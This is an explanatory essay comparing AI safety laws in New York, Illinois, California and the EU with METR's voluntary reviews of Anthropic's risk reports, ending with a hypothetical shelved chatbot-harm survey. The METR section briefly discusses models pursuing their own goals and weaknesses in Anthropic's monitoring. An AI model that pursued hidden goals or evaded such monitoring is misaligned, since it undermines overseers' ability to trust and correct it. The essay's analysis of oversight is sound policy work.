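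New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law, according to Davis Polk. IRMI, an insurance publisher, says a report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also report incidents, which could help in cases like the abandoned German website, where outsiders found the agents' posts. However, MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protection in earlier drafts.

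Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the auditor will check whether the developer complies with the law and assess its internal controls for compliance. The law also has rules on what auditors can see and on publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to outside verification.

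The audit's weakness is that the developer writes much of the standard it has to meet. Anthropic has a "frontier compliance framework" alongside its older safety policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a critic, Nathan Calvin, who says the framework is weaker than the policy and contains no binding provisions on internal use. By Mowshowitz's account, Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, an auditor could find that Anthropic had kept every promise in its framework even if it had ignored a stricter one elsewhere. Illinois does make it harder to weaken a framework quietly, because a developer must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

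The state laws protect individual employees more than teams. California forbids developers to punish staff who report a catastrophic danger, but this covers only employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. In Illinois, large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting process, give the employee who made a report monthly updates and send summaries to directors every quarter, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An engineer worried about a dangerous model could therefore bypass an unsympathetic manager, but none of the three laws would stop the company from dissolving the engineer's team.

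### European rules for AI models

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

Systemic risk is broader than California's concept of catastrophic risk. It can include significant harm to public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole, as long as the harm comes from the model's advanced capabilities and can spread widely. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail. Its signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta, agree to send the AI Office a report on each model's risks. The AI Office can also demand documents and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

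On paper, an unwelcome study could reach a European regulator even if no incident had occurred. In practice, that depends largely on whether the developer decides that the finding concerns a systemic risk. The code focuses mostly on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation, so a company could plausibly argue that a finding about unhappy users does not qualify.

### What happened when the EU tried this with platforms

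The EU's Digital Services Act is a better guide to how a broad duty works, because it has applied to the largest platforms since 2023 and covers the harms that Facebook's researchers studied. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess each year the risks their design and algorithms pose to such things as elections, children and mental well-being. They must also assess any new feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks before launching it. Each company must pay for an annual audit by an outside firm, and approved researchers can request internal data.

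The TikTok Lite case shows what a duty to assess risks can achieve. In April 2024 TikTok launched this version of its app in France and Spain, with a programme that rewarded people for tasks such as watching videos. The Commission opened a case because TikTok had not assessed the risks beforehand, including addiction among children. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and later made a binding promise not to bring them back in the EU. The Commission could act on the missing assessment alone, without proving that the programme had harmed anyone.

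The results for transparency are less impressive. Platforms published the first risk assessments and audits in late 2024, but they had written the assessments themselves and could remove confidential information. Civil society groups complained that the documents contained little data. Researchers have also struggled to get data directly. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access to public data too burdensome, and in December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. So far American lawsuits have probably revealed more about Meta's internal research than the EU's reports have.

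The Digital Services Act addresses one problem that the laws on frontier AI mostly do not. Each large platform must have a compliance department that is independent of its operations and reports directly to the board or its equivalent, and the platform cannot remove the department's head without the board's approval. At Facebook, the head of such a department could have told the board that policy staff were vetoing ranking changes, but could not have overruled Zuckerberg, who controlled the company. The rule on removal would also have protected only the department's head, not the 300 researchers.

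### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has gone beyond what the law requires by letting METR review its risk reports. These reviews are the best available test of voluntary scrutiny, and three of them show how much such scrutiny depends on access.

An early outside review concerned Anthropic's February 2026 report on whether its models could automate research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but mainly because of other evidence about the model that had come out since the report. It found the report's own evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing response as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report. METR caught the mistake in Anthropic's internal survey within months, while nobody outside Facebook could examine the Instagram surveys until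 Haugen had copied them.

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing goals of their own. The reviewers saw only the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and asked for only minor changes. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

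METR had much more access for the November assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on computing power, staffing and benchmark scores. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

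The dispute was over how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up at less than double. The private report was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It gave a central estimate of just under two, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Although 1.97 is less than two, these estimates are far too uncertain for the difference to mean anything. METR's own estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

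METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models it covered was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, in an amended filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. The timing suggests that the review may have had some influence, though Anthropic could have reached the same decision without it.

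Readers cannot check METR's main conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, because a description of how a company trains models twice as fast would help its rivals. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider can't tell which motive mattered more in a given case.

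Anthropic also ended one part of METR's work partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. That part was meant to examine how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. The reason may have been harmless, but outsiders would like someone to verify promises of this kind, such as OpenAI's pledge of computing power to its Superalignment team.

Gyges (2026) argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it had. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. During the November assessment, one team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's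 work. METR still published conclusions that Anthropic had reason to dislike. But Gyges seems to be right that Anthropic can take away METR's authority, and the dropped check is a good example.

The terms have since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, a month after Amodei compared such evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that the team has six researchers with company laptops and office space, and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can demand redactions only in set categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

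One of those categories is information covered by attorney-client privilege. In the District of Columbia case, the most revealing documents were researchers' accounts of lawyers advising them to remove or limit their findings. If something similar happened at Anthropic, METR might learn of it but be unable to publish the details. A bank supervisor also has legal powers that the bank cannot withdraw. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports a call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, and a subpoena would not depend on the company's consent.

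| Check | Can another department still block a fix? | Who outside receives findings? | Can the company disperse the team? | Can staff report concerns safely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Yes | The state, on catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, on catastrophic risk |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Yes | The state, mainly on incidents | Yes | No new protection |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Yes, though auditors assess compliance controls | The state and an auditor, on catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, including anonymously |
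| EU AI Act | Yes | The AI Office, on systemic risk | Yes | Yes, under EU whistleblower law |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, though a compliance officer can go to the board | The Commission, auditors and some researchers | Yes, except the compliance head | Yes, through a Commission tip line |
| METR at Anthropic | Yes | METR, which publishes with redactions | Yes | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR |

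### A survey that finds harm

Suppose an AI developer adds a feature to its chatbot that sends friendly messages to people who have not used it for a day. The feature brings in $300 million a year. The company's researchers survey a random sample of 20,000 of the feature's 40 million users, and 4% say it has made them feel more isolated or disrupted their sleep, which would be about 1.6 million people across all users. Self-reports can be unreliable, so the researchers propose switching the feature off for a random half of users for a month to measure its effect. Executives reject the experiment and shelve the survey.

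In California the company probably would not have to report the finding. Nobody has died, no model has escaped, and 1.6 million people each feeling somewhat worse does not count as a single incident. Even if 100 of them had seriously injured themselves, the 50-person threshold would not apply because the injuries would be separate events. SB 53's whistleblower protection probably would not cover the researcher either, because the researcher's job is to study well-being. California's general labour law protects people who report suspected lawbreaking, which could matter if the company had told parents the feature was harmless.

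The RAISE Act would not require a report either. Illinois's law has a similar focus on mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, according to MS Law Group, so an auditor would have no particular reason to ask for the survey. Latham & Watkins says the Illinois penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even if the law covered the survey, the feature would earn enough to pay the $3 million penalty in less than four days.

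The survey would be more likely to reach a regulator under European law. Under the AI Act, a cautious developer might include it in a report to the AI Office as evidence of a risk to public health, though a less cautious one could say the harm was too mild to count. The Digital Services Act would be stricter, but it would apply only if the Commission classed the chatbot as a very large platform or search engine. The company would then have to assess serious effects on mental well-being and keep the supporting documents for at least three years. The Commission could ask to see them, so executives would be taking a risk if they concealed the survey.

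An evaluator with employee-like access might also come across the survey, but METR's reviews have mostly been about catastrophic risk. The closest American check on this kind of harm is the independent auditor in Meta's settlement, which covers Meta alone, and only because dozens of states sued the company.

A rule would catch the survey reliably only if it applied to studies as well as incidents. It could require a developer to register each study of harm to its users when the study begins, and to give an auditor the result and management's response. Drug companies already register clinical trials, partly because some used to publish only favourable results. Registration would let the auditor ask why a study had stopped and, after a few years, see how often the company acted on bad results, which nobody outside Meta can calculate for Facebook. Registration would not force anyone to fix the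 chatbot, and executives could still refuse to start a study.

### Paperwork, candour and secrecy

Critics often object that companies will treat all these rules as paperwork, and that is a real risk, especially where a company writes its own framework and pays its own auditor. An auditor who confirms that a risk committee met four times learns very little about whether it listened to anyone. But regulators can tell when a company has not met a simple requirement. The Commission could act quickly on TikTok Lite because a required document did not exist. A sensible audit would therefore check that the right committees exist and also trace a few unwelcome findings from the researcher to the final decision.

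Another objection is that researchers will write less frankly if they expect outsiders to read their work. In Horwitz's view, Facebook's staff were candid because they did not expect this. A duty to disclose studies but not to conduct them could also reduce research, because a company could comply by not doing any. The Digital Services Act addresses part of this problem by requiring risk assessments. Regulators can also receive reports in confidence, as California does, so that a researcher's blunt memo does not automatically reach the press or the courts, but the public then has to trust the regulator to act.

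Security and trade secrets are the strongest reasons for keeping some findings private. Anthropic says publishing everything could help malicious actors or reveal commercially sensitive details about training. A test that shows how a model could help someone make a pathogen should not be published. SB 53 lets developers redact information for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety, but they must describe the kind of information they removed, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

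These reasons are much weaker for research on ordinary users. A survey of lonely people would not help anyone make a weapon, and learning that 4% of them felt worse would not help a rival train a better model. The company might still lose customers or face lawsuits over the finding, but those are not security risks. A rule could reasonably let developers withhold technical details while requiring them to publish what they asked users, how many answered and what the answers were.
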